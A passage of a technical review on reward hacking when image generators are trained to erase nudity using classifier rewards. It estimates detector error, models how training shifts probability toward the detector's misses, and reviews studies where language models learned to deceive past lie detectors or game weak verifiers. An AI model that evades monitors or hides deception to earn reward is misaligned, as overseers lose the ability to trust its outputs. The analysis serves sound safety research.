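If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are known, the true rate of nude images can be estimated from the flagged rate. The flagged images include both nude images that the detector catches and other images that it flags by mistake.

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

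true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose NudeNet flags 50 of an erased model's 1,000 images. With the values that Liu and colleagues found for generated images, a sensitivity of 0.569 and a specificity of 0.998 (0.9976 before rounding), the estimate is

(0.05 + 0.9976 − 1) / (0.569 + 0.9976 − 1) = 0.0476 / 0.5666 = 8.4%

So about 84 of the 1,000 images show nudity. NudeNet caught 48 of them, missed 36, and flagged 2 others by mistake.

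The denominator measures how well the detector distinguishes nude images from clothed ones. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags both equally often, in which case the correction is impossible. For Q16 on generated images it is only about 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of about 20 points in the estimate. Correcting a Q16 result for nudity is therefore close to useless.

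The correction also gives badly wrong results if the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of image. NudeNet flagged 30.5% of cases for *VisualErase* under UnlearnDiffAtk, and the same values correct this to a true rate of about 53%, but the LlavaGuard rule found 0%. If the rule was right, NudeNet passed only 82 of 118 cases without nudity, a specificity of 69% instead of 99.8%. The rule may have missed some nudes, but the 53% would be correct only if it had missed dozens. It is safer to measure the detector's errors on a labelled sample of the erased model's own images, produced under the same kind of attack.

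### What zero detections can show

Suppose an erased model draws one image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and NudeNet flags none of them. The flagged rate could still be above zero, and its 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a run with no flags would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^4703 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.064%

This bound applies to the rate of flagged images. If NudeNet catches 56.9% of nude images, the bound on the rate of nude images is 0.064% / 0.569, or about 0.11%, which would be roughly 5 images in a run of 4,703. With Q16's sensitivity of 5.8%, the same clean result would allow a rate of about 1.1%, or 52 images.

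At a specificity of 99.76%, NudeNet should wrongly flag about 11 of 4,703 images that contain no nudity, and the chance that it flags none is less than 1 in 10,000. A run with no flags would suggest that the detector behaves differently on these images than on the test set. A higher threshold could explain this, but it would also reduce sensitivity and so raise the bound on the true rate.

The 8 detections that Farashah and colleagues report show the same difficulty. They come from at most 8 images, or 0.17% of the total, which is fewer than the expected number of false alarms. The correction formula therefore gives a negative rate, so the best estimate is zero, but the data don't rule out a small amount of nudity. If the 8 detections came from 8 different images and all were real nudes, the 95% upper bound would be 0.31% for the flagged rate and about 0.54% for the true rate.

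The bound also depends on the prompts. I2P covers seven categories of inappropriate content, so many of its prompts would not produce nudity even in the original model. Suppose only 500 of them would. If none of those 500 were flagged, the upper bound would be 0.6% on the flagged rate and, at NudeNet's sensitivity, about 1.1% on the true rate. The 1.1% figure is the relevant one for someone who asks the model for a nude.

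All these estimates assume that the detector is as sensitive to the erased model's images as it was to the test images. Liu and colleagues' results cast doubt on this even for unedited models, since Q16's sensitivity fell from 38.7% on NudeNet's dataset to 5.8% on generated images. The nudity that survives erasure may be smaller, more stylised or partly hidden, and so harder to detect. Sensitivity could fall further when the detector also supplies the reward, because the model receives the full reward for any nude the detector misses. If NudeNet caught only 10% of the remaining nudes, flagging none of 4,703 images would be compatible with a true rate of 0.64%, or about 30 nude images.

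## Why would training teach a model to evade the detector?

Training on a detector's reward makes every output that passes the detector more common, including those that still contain the target. The detector's sensitivity can therefore collapse during training even if the detector is unchanged. How much of the target survives depends largely on how common these missed outputs were at the start and on whether anything else in the reward favours them.

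### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true one. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two models, A and B, for which

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

J is a model's average reward. For nudity erasure, J_proxy is the share of images that the detector passes, and J_true is the share without nudity. Suppose half of model A's images are clothed bathers and half are nudes that the detector catches, while model B draws only charcoal nudes that the detector misses. Model A has a J_proxy and J_true of 0.5, while model B has a J_proxy of 1 and a J_true of 0. Going from A to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so one kind of missed nude is enough to make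 the reward hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is nearly unavoidable. If a model can have any mix of output probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all models identically or one of them is constant. A detector that makes mistakes meets neither condition. But hackability requires only that there be a pair of models that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, and Skalse and colleagues warn that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether training leads to a model like B depends on how it shifts probability between outputs.

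### Where the probability goes

GRPO with a KL penalty is an approximate way to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability of output y, and p(y) is the new model's. At the best possible p, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise the total. The marginal value of probability must therefore be the same for every output:

r(y) − β × log(p(y) / p₀(y)) = constant

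Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. So an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this kind of training as a filter, because two outputs with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other.

Suppose 60% of a model's outputs show the concept and the detector flags them, 10% show it and the detector misses them, and 30% lack it. The reward is 1 for an unflagged output and 0 for a flagged one, and β is 0.2. Training multiplies the weight of every unflagged output by exp(5), or about 148, and leaves the weight of flagged outputs unchanged. The three weights become 0.6, 14.8 and 44.5. Dividing each by their sum gives the rounded figures in the second column of this table.

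| | Before training | After training | After training with a bonus of 0.2 for keeping the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present, flagged | 60% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Concept present, missed | 10% | 24.7% | 46.6% |
| Concept absent | 30% | 74.2% | 51.5% |
| Concept present in total | 70% | 25.8% | 48.5% |
| Detector's sensitivity | 86% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.99, and the flagged rate falls from 60% to 1.0%. Yet about a quarter of the outputs still show the concept, because the detector's misses make up the same share of passing outputs as before training (10 of every 40). Sensitivity falls from 86% to 3.9% because training has removed nearly all the outputs that the detector catches and kept the ones it misses.

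Correcting the flagged rate with the old sensitivity gives an estimate of only 1.2% (1.0% divided by 0.857), when the true figure is 25.8%. The training log doesn't help either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker scores each answer. It proves that even the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting the errors that the checker accepts.

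The last column of the table assumes a second reward of 0.2 for every output that keeps the concept. Some erasure methods, such as Han and Lee's, also reward an image for matching its prompt, and a nude may match a prompt for a nude figure better than a clothed figure does. An output that keeps the concept but escapes the detector now earns 1.2, while an output without the concept earns 1, so training favours evading the detector. The concept survives in 48.5% of outputs, but the detector flags only 1.9% of outputs.

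With the bonus, a weaker KL penalty eventually makes matters worse:

| β | Flagged | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.8% | 44.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 71.1% |

At β = 0.1, the concept is almost completely erased according to the detector, but it is actually slightly more common than in the original model. Without the bonus, the same change in β would bring the concept down to 25.0%, and a smaller β could not reduce it further.

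*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where the trained model has a lower true reward than the model it started from. Only the 71.1% result meets that definition, since training made the concept rarer in all the others. Under the broader definition, the growth in missed outputs counts as reward hacking in every case.

The mix of images a model produces before training can matter as much as the reward. Prompts chosen to bring out nudity produce few clothed images for training to reinforce. Suppose 95% of the original images show nudity and the detector catches 56.9% of those, NudeNet's sensitivity on generated images. With β at 0.2 and no bonus, the formula implies that the detector would flag only 0.8% of images after training, although 89% would still show nudity.

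### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the end point of ideal training, and the example assumes the detector's only errors are misses. False alarms make the result worse. If the detector also flags a third of the outputs that lack the concept, training suppresses those too, and the concept remains in 34% of outputs instead of 25.8%.

The example also uses a pass/fail reward. With a graded reward, training can also drift towards the detector's blind spots in small steps.

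Under the formula, an output that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The practical limit is tighter because, as Balbastre and colleagues point out, GRPO can reinforce only what the model samples during training. A kind of miss that occurs once in 10,000 images may never be sampled. However, learning can transfer between prompts. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced the DDPO method, the original model never got prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" right, but it could still improve on them by learning from easier prompts.

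Because all prompts share the same weights, training can also make one output more likely relative to another that earns the same reward. Li and colleagues measured this in a very small language model that answered 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the questions. Training cut that share to 2.5% when each question had its own accepted wrong answer. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for every question, the share after training averaged 16.0% but varied widely between runs, and a larger learning rate raised it by 60 percentage points.

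When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one question, training makes that answer more likely on every question, and a rejection makes it less likely on every question. A mistake that the checker accepts on only one question therefore tends to disappear. A nudity classifier that misses charcoal sketches probably misses them whatever the prompt, so erasure may be closer to the case in which hacking grew. However, the model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the direction of the change depended on the learning rate.

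### Evidence from other tasks

A model can defeat one classifier without losing the information it was trained to detect. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to turn tweets into representations, which a second network used for a task such as predicting sentiment. A third network, the adversary, was trained to predict the writer's race, gender or age from the same representations, while the first network was trained to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to around 50%, or chance level.

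Elazar and Goldberg then froze the first network and trained a new classifier with the same design as the adversary, on the same data. Its accuracy was between 56.0% and 63.1%, compared with 59.4% to 71.5% when the network had been trained without an adversary, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information. Using five adversaries at once lowered one result from 56.0% to 54.8%, but no set-up removed the information completely.

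Unlike a fixed nudity classifier, this adversary kept learning throughout training, and it was still misleading. However, the experiment examined a network's representations, not its outputs.

Work on reward models adds a time course. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its score as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training pushes that score too far. A fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and then declines. The fitted curve is

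R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold score is back at its starting level when d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times as far from the original model. The worked example with the bonus has the same shape, since the share of outputs without the concept rises and then falls as β shrinks.

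A similar change can happen halfway through a single training run. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model to find rules such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One copy's checker tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so an answer that listed the eastbound trains by name could pass. The other copy's checker renamed the trains before testing the answer, so such lists failed.

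In the run with the weaker checker, the scores from the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10, while it stayed near zero under the stricter checker. A developer who had stopped the weaker-checker run at step 200 would have seen no sign of hacking. Longer training also seems to have mattered in a published model. OLMo-3 32B produced no such shortcuts in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, produced 13.

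The judge's accuracy can make a large difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical and science questions, using another model as the judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria newly satisfied according to the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three stronger models.

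| Training judge | Subject | Rejected early in training | Rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Science | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

Before training, the weaker judge disagreed with the panel on 17% of medical criteria and the stronger one on 8%. With training, this twofold difference in error grew to about a sevenfold difference in the number of wrongly credited criteria. The kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit to an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, barely changed. So in these runs the model mostly triggered more of the errors that the judge already made, as the filter account would predict.

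Image generators can exploit a judge too. In one DDPO experiment, a vision-language model called LLaVA described each image, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write text resembling the number instead of drawing that many, and LLaVA read the text as the requested count. One picture showed eight turtles beneath the words "sixx ttutttas".

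In another DDPO experiment, which rewarded pictures of animals doing human activities, nearly all the images became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not specify a style. The paper suggests that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that the original training data mostly showed such scenes as cartoons. Either way, rewarding content changed the style, which is a concern if a nudity detector works less well on drawings than on photographs.

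### Training with a lie detector

The most detailed measurement of when a model evades a detector comes from research on deception, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive answer denies it.

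They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples. The detector is a linear probe on the middle layer of the original language model, which was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in most experiments. They then simulated labellers who choose between two answers and prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector has flagged it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. With these values, the labellers chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 12% of the time.

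A reward model learned from these choices, and GRPO trained the language model to score well on it. The comparison method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers without generating new ones. GPT-4o then judged whether each trained model's answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

With GRPO, the outcome changed sharply with the detector's sensitivity. Below about 70% to 75%, more than 85% of the answers were deceptive. Above that range, the models became mostly honest. With DPO, deception rose gradually as sensitivity fell, and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. Three of the trained models show the contrast:

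| Training method | Detector's sensitivity | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The label values suggest that the second model had learned which lies would pass. At a sensitivity of 57%, a random lie would receive an average reward of 0.57 × (−1) + 0.43 × 2 = 0.29, much less than the 1 for telling the truth. Lying therefore gets more reward than honesty only if the model can favour lies that the detector misses. Nearly all of this model's answers scored below the detector's threshold. Many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but raised more false alarms.

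Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the methods to exploration. GRPO trains the model on its own answers, so it can find and reinforce those that fool the detector. DPO uses one fixed pair of answers per question. This doesn't always prevent over-optimization, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also follow the rise-and-fall curve when trained too far.

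The strength of the KL penalty, β, mattered most when the detector was weak. When the detector's sensitivity was about 68%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies if β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At a sensitivity of about 91%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave think that undetected lies were then too rare in the data for the reward model to learn that labellers preferred them. A more powerful reward model generally led to more deception at the same sensitivity, which supports this explanation.

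In a follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, holding the KL divergence near 0.15. At a sensitivity of 99%, meaning the detector caught 99% of the lies in the test data, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

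They also tried penalising every flagged answer, truthful or not, which is closer to how an erasure reward works. Undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20% when the detector's sensitivity was 90% or more, about the same as with the original method. False alarms became a serious problem when the detector was trained on other models' answers. In one such test with an 8-billion-parameter model, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers.

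Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that two things predicted the final rate of undetected deception: how often the model produced undetected lies before reinforcement learning, and how strongly the reward model preferred those lies to honest answers. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the two effects did not differ significantly in size. These results fit the formula, in which the new probability depends on both the old probability and the reward.

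### What carries over to erasure

Erasure with GRPO involves the same exploration that Cundy and Gleave blame for evasion. NudeNet's sensitivity of 50% to 57% is also well below the 70% level at which the GRPO models turned deceptive. That level is not a threshold for erasure, since Cundy and Gleave expect it to change with the dataset.

Their rewards encouraged evasion more than a plain erasure reward does. An undetected lie earned twice the reward of the truth, whereas when a detector supplies the only reward, a nude it misses earns the same as a clothed bather. With equal rewards, the formula predicts that misses grow only in proportion to other outputs that pass the detector. Adding a reward for matching the prompt could restore the incentive to evade, so developers who use one should expect more evasion than those who reward only the concept's absence, unless they rewrite the prompts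 or score the match against a version of the prompt without the concept.

The reassuring result for sensitive detectors may not apply to erasure either. In the lie-detector experiments, the language model was rewarded through a separate reward model, which could fail to learn about the detector's rare misses. An erasure detector usually supplies the reward directly, so even a rare miss earns full reward. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that when Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) put lie detectors directly into the reinforcement learning loop, models learned to obscure their deception unless the KL penalty was strong enough or the detector's penalty had a large enough weight.

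The advice to use a strong KL penalty is the hardest to transfer to unlearning. Cundy and Gleave recommend it to keep the trained model close to a trusted, honest one, but in unlearning it pulls the model back towards the concept. In the worked example without the bonus, raising β from 0.2 to 1 increases the share of outputs with the concept from 25.8% to 51.7%. The higher β also makes the problem easier to see, because the detector flags 35.6% of outputs instead of 1.0%.

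## What happens when an image classifier supplies the reward?

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published at least six systems that use reinforcement learning to stop an image generator from producing nudity and, in some cases, other unsafe images. In four of them, the researchers fine-tuned the generator and counted nudity with a detector that had not supplied the reward. That detector found 91% to 98% fewer exposed body parts after training, so the generators probably didn't just learn to produce nudity that the reward detector misses. But none of the four papers reports a count by human reviewers, so it is unclear how much nudity both detectors missed.

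### How each system computes its reward

*ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024), an early system, used the NudeNet detector both in the training reward and to score the finished model. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a reward that combined two scores: a NudeNet score that weighted each exposed body part by how revealing it is, and a CLIP score for how well the image fits the prompt.

Vysotskyi and colleagues used different detectors for training and evaluation. Their reward for nudity is r = 1 − p, with no other term, where p comes from the public Falconsai detector. They scored the result with NudeNet. To get training prompts, they had a vision-language model caption images from a dataset that includes both drawings and photographs, so the training also covered drawn nudity.

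Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, did without a nudity classifier. They used a CLIP-type model, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors) that point in similar directions when an image and a text match. They averaged the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and of three unsafe phrases, such as "pornographic material". The difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, is the safety direction v. If a prompt's vector t points away from v, the reward for an image with vector z is

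r = z · (t + 0.5v) / ‖t + 0.5v‖

For other prompts, the reward is z · t. The generator still receives the original request for a nude figure on a beach, but the reward measures how well the image matches a version of that request shifted towards the safe phrases.

The remaining two fine-tuning systems share a training judge, a classifier from 2020 called NSFW-Detection-DL. It gives each image a neutral score n and an unsafe score u, and both systems reward n − 2u. They differ in what they add to it. For *FlowErase-RL*, GPT-4 wrote prompts containing nudity and, for each one, the most similar prompt without it. The reward is

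r = n − 2u + CLIP(image, prompt without nudity)

Some batches use unrelated prompts instead, and the model earns reward for images that match the prompt and stay close to a reference image. The share of these batches rises and falls with the erasure reward.

Han and Li (2026), in *ForceForget*, who also worked on ShieldDiff, used

r = (n − 2u) + CLIP(image, filtered caption) + CLIP(image, "a photo of person wearing cloth")

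A captioning model describes the newly generated image, and a word filter deletes terms such as "nude" from the description. Han and Li rescale the classifier and CLIP parts of the reward to run from 0 to 1 before adding them together.

Han and Lee train a controller to steer a frozen generator, using an unsafe score that combines NudeNet with OpenAI's moderation service. Every few denoising steps, the controller chooses how strongly to push the image away from unsafe content. It is rewarded when the predicted unsafe score falls and penalized for strong interventions. The final reward also includes the unsafe score of the finished image. Because the generator's weights never change, switching off the controller restores the original model, so the method can at best suppress unsafe content.

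Some of the fine-tuned models have a similar weakness. Vysotskyi and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues, and Han and Li each trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. Han and Li's adapter still worked when they moved it from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to version 1.5 without further training. If a developer distributes such an adapter as a separate file, users can leave it out.

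### What the detectors found after training

Except in the first and last rows, the numbers below are counts of body parts that NudeNet detected in images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts. The last column leaves out feet, bellies and armpits, which NudeNet also reports.

| System | Training judge | Scoring judge | Before → after | Without feet, bellies and armpits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldDiff, Han and colleagues | NudeNet | NudeNet | 97.8% of images pass afterwards | – |
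| Vysotskyi and colleagues | Falconsai | NudeNet | 743 → 40 | 362 → 26 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, Kumar and colleagues | CLIP-type model | NudeNet | 646 → 31 | 304 → 4 |
| *FlowErase-RL*, on FLUX | 2020 classifier | NudeNet | 602 → 53 | 213 → 28 |
| ForceForget, Han and Li | 2020 classifier | NudeNet | 810 → 38 | 435 → 10 |
| Han and Lee, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | NudeNet and OpenAI moderation | The same two | 41% → 21% of images unsafe | – |

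The totals exaggerate how much nudity there was to remove. Of the 602 detections for FLUX, a newer image generator, 389 were feet, bellies or armpits. Leaving these out also shows differences between systems with similar totals. Vysotskyi and colleagues' system ended with 40 detections and Han and Li's with 38, but 26 of the 40 were breasts, buttocks or genitals, compared with 10 of the 38.

Small differences between the final totals mean little, because the totals already differ before any erasure. Three of the papers report 646, 743 and 810 detections for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, though all three used the same prompts and ran NudeNet at a threshold of 0.6. The highest total is 25% above the lowest. Vysotskyi and colleagues also compare their model, which they built from version 1.5, with the original version 1.4.

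ShieldDiff's 97.8% is the share of images that pass NudeNet, not the share of nudity removed. Han and Li found that 78.3% of images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 already passed on I2P's sexual prompts, and 99.2% passed with their adapter. If ShieldDiff started from a similar level, its flagged share fell from about 22% to 2%. This is a large drop, but the detector that measured it also supplied the reward.

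Han and Lee report a smaller effect. Their controller cut the share of unsafe images on ordinary prompts from 41% to 21%, or to 19% according to their ablation table. SAFREE, a method that needs no training, also reached 21%. The comparison should favour Han and Lee's controller, since it was trained on the same detectors that scored the images.

### Why the reward also asks for a match

A reward based only on a classifier is high for any image without detectable nudity, including one of a blank wall. Kumar and colleagues tried an extreme version, using the negative of the image's CLIP similarity to a nudity prompt as the reward. NudeNet's average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but the images lost their structure and FID worsened from 90.91 to 167.49. With the steering reward, the unsafe score was even lower, at 0.002, and FID was 98.52.

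A matching reward is meant to prevent such damage, but its effect on evasion depends on the text the image must match. ShieldDiff, like Han and Lee, rewards a match with the original prompt, which can favour nudes that the detector misses. *FlowErase-RL* mostly avoids this problem by using a text such as "a figure on a beach", which a clothed bather matches at least as well as a nude one. The steering reward in SafeDiffusion-R1 has a similar purpose, but it applies the safety direction at half strength, which may not cancel every trace of a very explicit prompt.

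In ForceForget, only the term that matches the image to a fixed sentence about a person wearing clothes rewards clothing. The other matching term uses a filtered caption and mainly rewards images with a recognisable subject. If the generator produces an image of a nude woman with blond hair, the filtered caption becomes "a woman with blond hair", which the nude image still matches well.

That sentence has its own risk, since a model could satisfy it by drawing the same clothed person for every unsafe prompt. Han and colleagues saw this with SalUn, an older method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. All of SalUn's images for I2P's sexual prompts passed NudeNet, but they closely resembled what the original model draws for "a photo of a person wearing clothes". *FlowErase-RL* also acknowledges that its method reduces image variety.

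Han and Li tested the two parts of their reward separately. In the table below, "pass" is the share of images, generated from 931 sexual prompts, in which NudeNet detected no nudity. "Match" is the CLIP score on 1,000 everyday captions, where higher is better.

| Epoch | Classifier reward only: pass | Match | Matching reward only: pass | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.76% | 31.05 | 91.94% | 31.15 |
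| 20 | 90.12% | 30.64 | 92.48% | 31.05 |
| 30 | 95.70% | 30.26 | 93.56% | 31.02 |
| 40 | 96.24% | 21.16 | 93.45% | 30.94 |
| 50 | 96.13% | 29.84 | 93.89% | 31.01 |

With only the classifier reward, the pass rate rose by about five points while the match score fell from 31.05 to 29.84. The match score of 21.16 at epoch 40 is probably a misprint. A model that had lost almost a third of its match score would be unlikely to regain most of it in ten epochs, especially when the reward did not depend on it. A value near 30 would fit the rest of the column.

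The falling match score shows that the classifier reward made the model worse at handling ordinary prompts. Because the everyday captions don't describe nudity, the score can't show how the nudity disappeared. These numbers could come from a model that had lost the concept or from one that had switched to nudes that both detectors miss.

More surprisingly, the right-hand side of the table shows that rewarding clothed people produced most of the reduction without any nudity classifier. NudeNet flagged 57 of 931 images at epoch 50 under the matching reward alone, compared with 36 under the classifier reward. It would have flagged about 202 at the unmodified version 1.5's pass rate. Han and Li nonetheless write that the model "struggles to erase the nudity concept" with only the matching reward. The result supports the method, because it didn't depend on the 2020 classifier and so can't be explained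 by that classifier's flaws.

Differences of a few points in this ablation could easily be noise. When Han and Li weighted the two rewards equally, 97.96% of images passed. When they doubled the weight of the classifier reward, 81.95% passed, far below the 96.13% for the classifier reward alone. Adding a small matching reward seems unlikely to do so much harm when adding a larger one helps. More likely, results vary a lot between training runs. The paper gives only one figure for each setting.

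Rewards meant to preserve other abilities can also affect erasure. When *FlowErase-RL* erased gas pumps without the batches of unrelated prompts, a classifier still recognised gas pumps at 88.8% of the original rate, compared with zero when the batches were included. The reward for erasing an object is only a CLIP match between the image and a prompt that leaves the object out, so this experiment doesn't test a nudity classifier as a reward. For nudity, the full method left FLUX's image quality about the same (FID went from 21.98 to 21.27) but badly damaged Stable Diffusion 1.4.

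### The rise in male genitalia

If a model learns to evade the classifier that supplies its reward, the kinds of nudity that the classifier misses should remain or become more common while other kinds disappear. One number in *FlowErase-RL* fits this pattern. Detections of male genitalia rose from 4 to 11, while detections of female breasts fell from 188 to 13 and of bellies from 158 to 1. If the 2020 classifier often misses male genitalia, images of them would have kept earning a high reward.

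The increase could also be due to chance. If each of the 15 detections were equally likely to come from either model, the trained model would get 11 or more of them about 6% of the time. Chance is more plausible still because this was the only one of eight categories to rise. Some of the 11 could also be false alarms, perhaps on folds of cloth or distorted bodies.

Two other results are evidence against evasion. Detections of bare male chests fell from 6 to 0, which would be odd if the model had started drawing more nude men. When Han and Li trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same classifier and the same weights, detections of male genitalia fell from 10 to 0. A blind spot in the classifier therefore can't produce the rise by itself, though it could still matter for a different generator and different prompts.

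Chance or false alarms seem more likely than evasion to explain the rise. The detections come from at most 11 images, so one person could settle the question in a few minutes by looking at them, but *FlowErase-RL* does not discuss the rise.

### Two judges, two rankings

Kumar and colleagues also trained a version of SafeDiffusion-R1 that uses only the unsafe phrases to define the safety direction. This version does better than the main one when measured with NudeNet, but far worse when measured with Q16.

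| | Original model | Main version | Unsafe phrases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| The same, without feet, bellies and armpits | 304 | 4 | 3 |
| Q16: all I2P prompts | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Q16: sexual prompts | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Q16: harassment prompts | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |

The paper's abstract gives the best result from each judge, 15 detections and 18.07%, but no single model achieved both.

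The judges disagree mostly because they measure different things. The second version scores better on NudeNet almost entirely because of feet, bellies and armpits. For breasts, buttocks and genitals, the two versions are nearly tied, at 4 and 3. Q16 covers many kinds of harm, but the unsafe phrases describe only sexual content. Without the safe phrases, the reward does little to discourage violence or harassment, and the second version did slightly worse than the original model on harassment prompts.

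The gap on sexual prompts is harder to explain. Q16 flagged 27.18% of the second version's images and 11.60% of the main version's. The extra flagged images might contain nudity that NudeNet misses, which would suggest evasion. But Q16 caught fewer than 40% of the nudes in every test by Liu and colleagues, so it must flag many of these images for other reasons. Inspecting the images that Q16 flags and NudeNet passes would show what they contain.

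NudeNet and Q16 also give conflicting results for other erasure methods. Han and Li compared their system, ForceForget, with DuMo and MACE, which do not use reinforcement learning. NudeNet counted 45 body parts for DuMo and 117 for MACE. But on sexual prompts, Q16 flagged 33.1% of DuMo's images and only 12.5% of MACE's, compared with 35.6% of the original model's. ForceForget had low scores on both detectors, with 38 body parts and 13.2% of images flagged, but the Q16 figure comes from a version trained to remove violence as well as nudity.

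### What a second detector can show

Suppose a model draws 1,000 nude images and the training judge flags 900 of them. Training replaces those 900 with clothed figures and leaves the other 100 unchanged, so the true number of nude images falls by 90%. Suppose also that NudeNet, the outside judge, flagged 570 of the original 1,000. The number it flags after training depends on whether it tends to miss the same images as the training judge.

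| | NudeNet before | NudeNet after | Reported fall | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two judges' misses are unrelated | 570 | 57 | 90% | 90% |
| NudeNet catches only 10 of the 100 survivors | 570 | 10 | 98% | 90% |

If training had taught the model only to exploit quirks of the training judge, most of the nudity would remain and NudeNet would still detect about half of it. The large falls in NudeNet's counts make that very unlikely for the four systems with an outside judge. But when both judges miss some of the same images, the outside judge overstates the improvement, and the more their misses overlap, the better the result looks. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the missed images don't become more common during training.

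Neither *FlowErase-RL* nor Han and Li report how often NudeNet and the 2020 classifier miss the same images, though running both on a set of labelled nudes would show it. The two papers also don't independently confirm each other, since they share a training detector and a scoring detector. If both detectors miss the same kinds of images, the results of both papers are affected.

With both of ForceForget's rewards at equal weight, NudeNet flagged 2.04% of images from the sexual prompts. Correcting for the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured on generated images gives a true rate of about 3%, compared with about 38% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5. But if NudeNet catches only 10% of the nudes that survive training, the true rate is about 18%. Nudity fell in either case, but the difference between 3% and 18% would matter a lot to someone deciding whether to release the model.

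The training detector and an outside judge might both miss the concept in drawings, for example. Han and Li warn that this kind of training can push a model towards cartoon-like images, and their examples of failures include benign images of poor quality. None of the four papers with an outside judge reports detection rates separately for drawings and photographs.

People could check for such blind spots directly. Vysotskyi and colleagues warn that their model might fool the detector without losing the concept, and they suggest human evaluation as a safeguard, but they did not do any. Their paper, like the other three, prints sample images, which can show that the model sometimes draws a suitable replacement but not how often. If people looked at 300 randomly chosen images that both detectors had passed and found no nudity, they could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such images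 contain it.

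## What happens when a word list, a refusal classifier or a language model supplies the reward?

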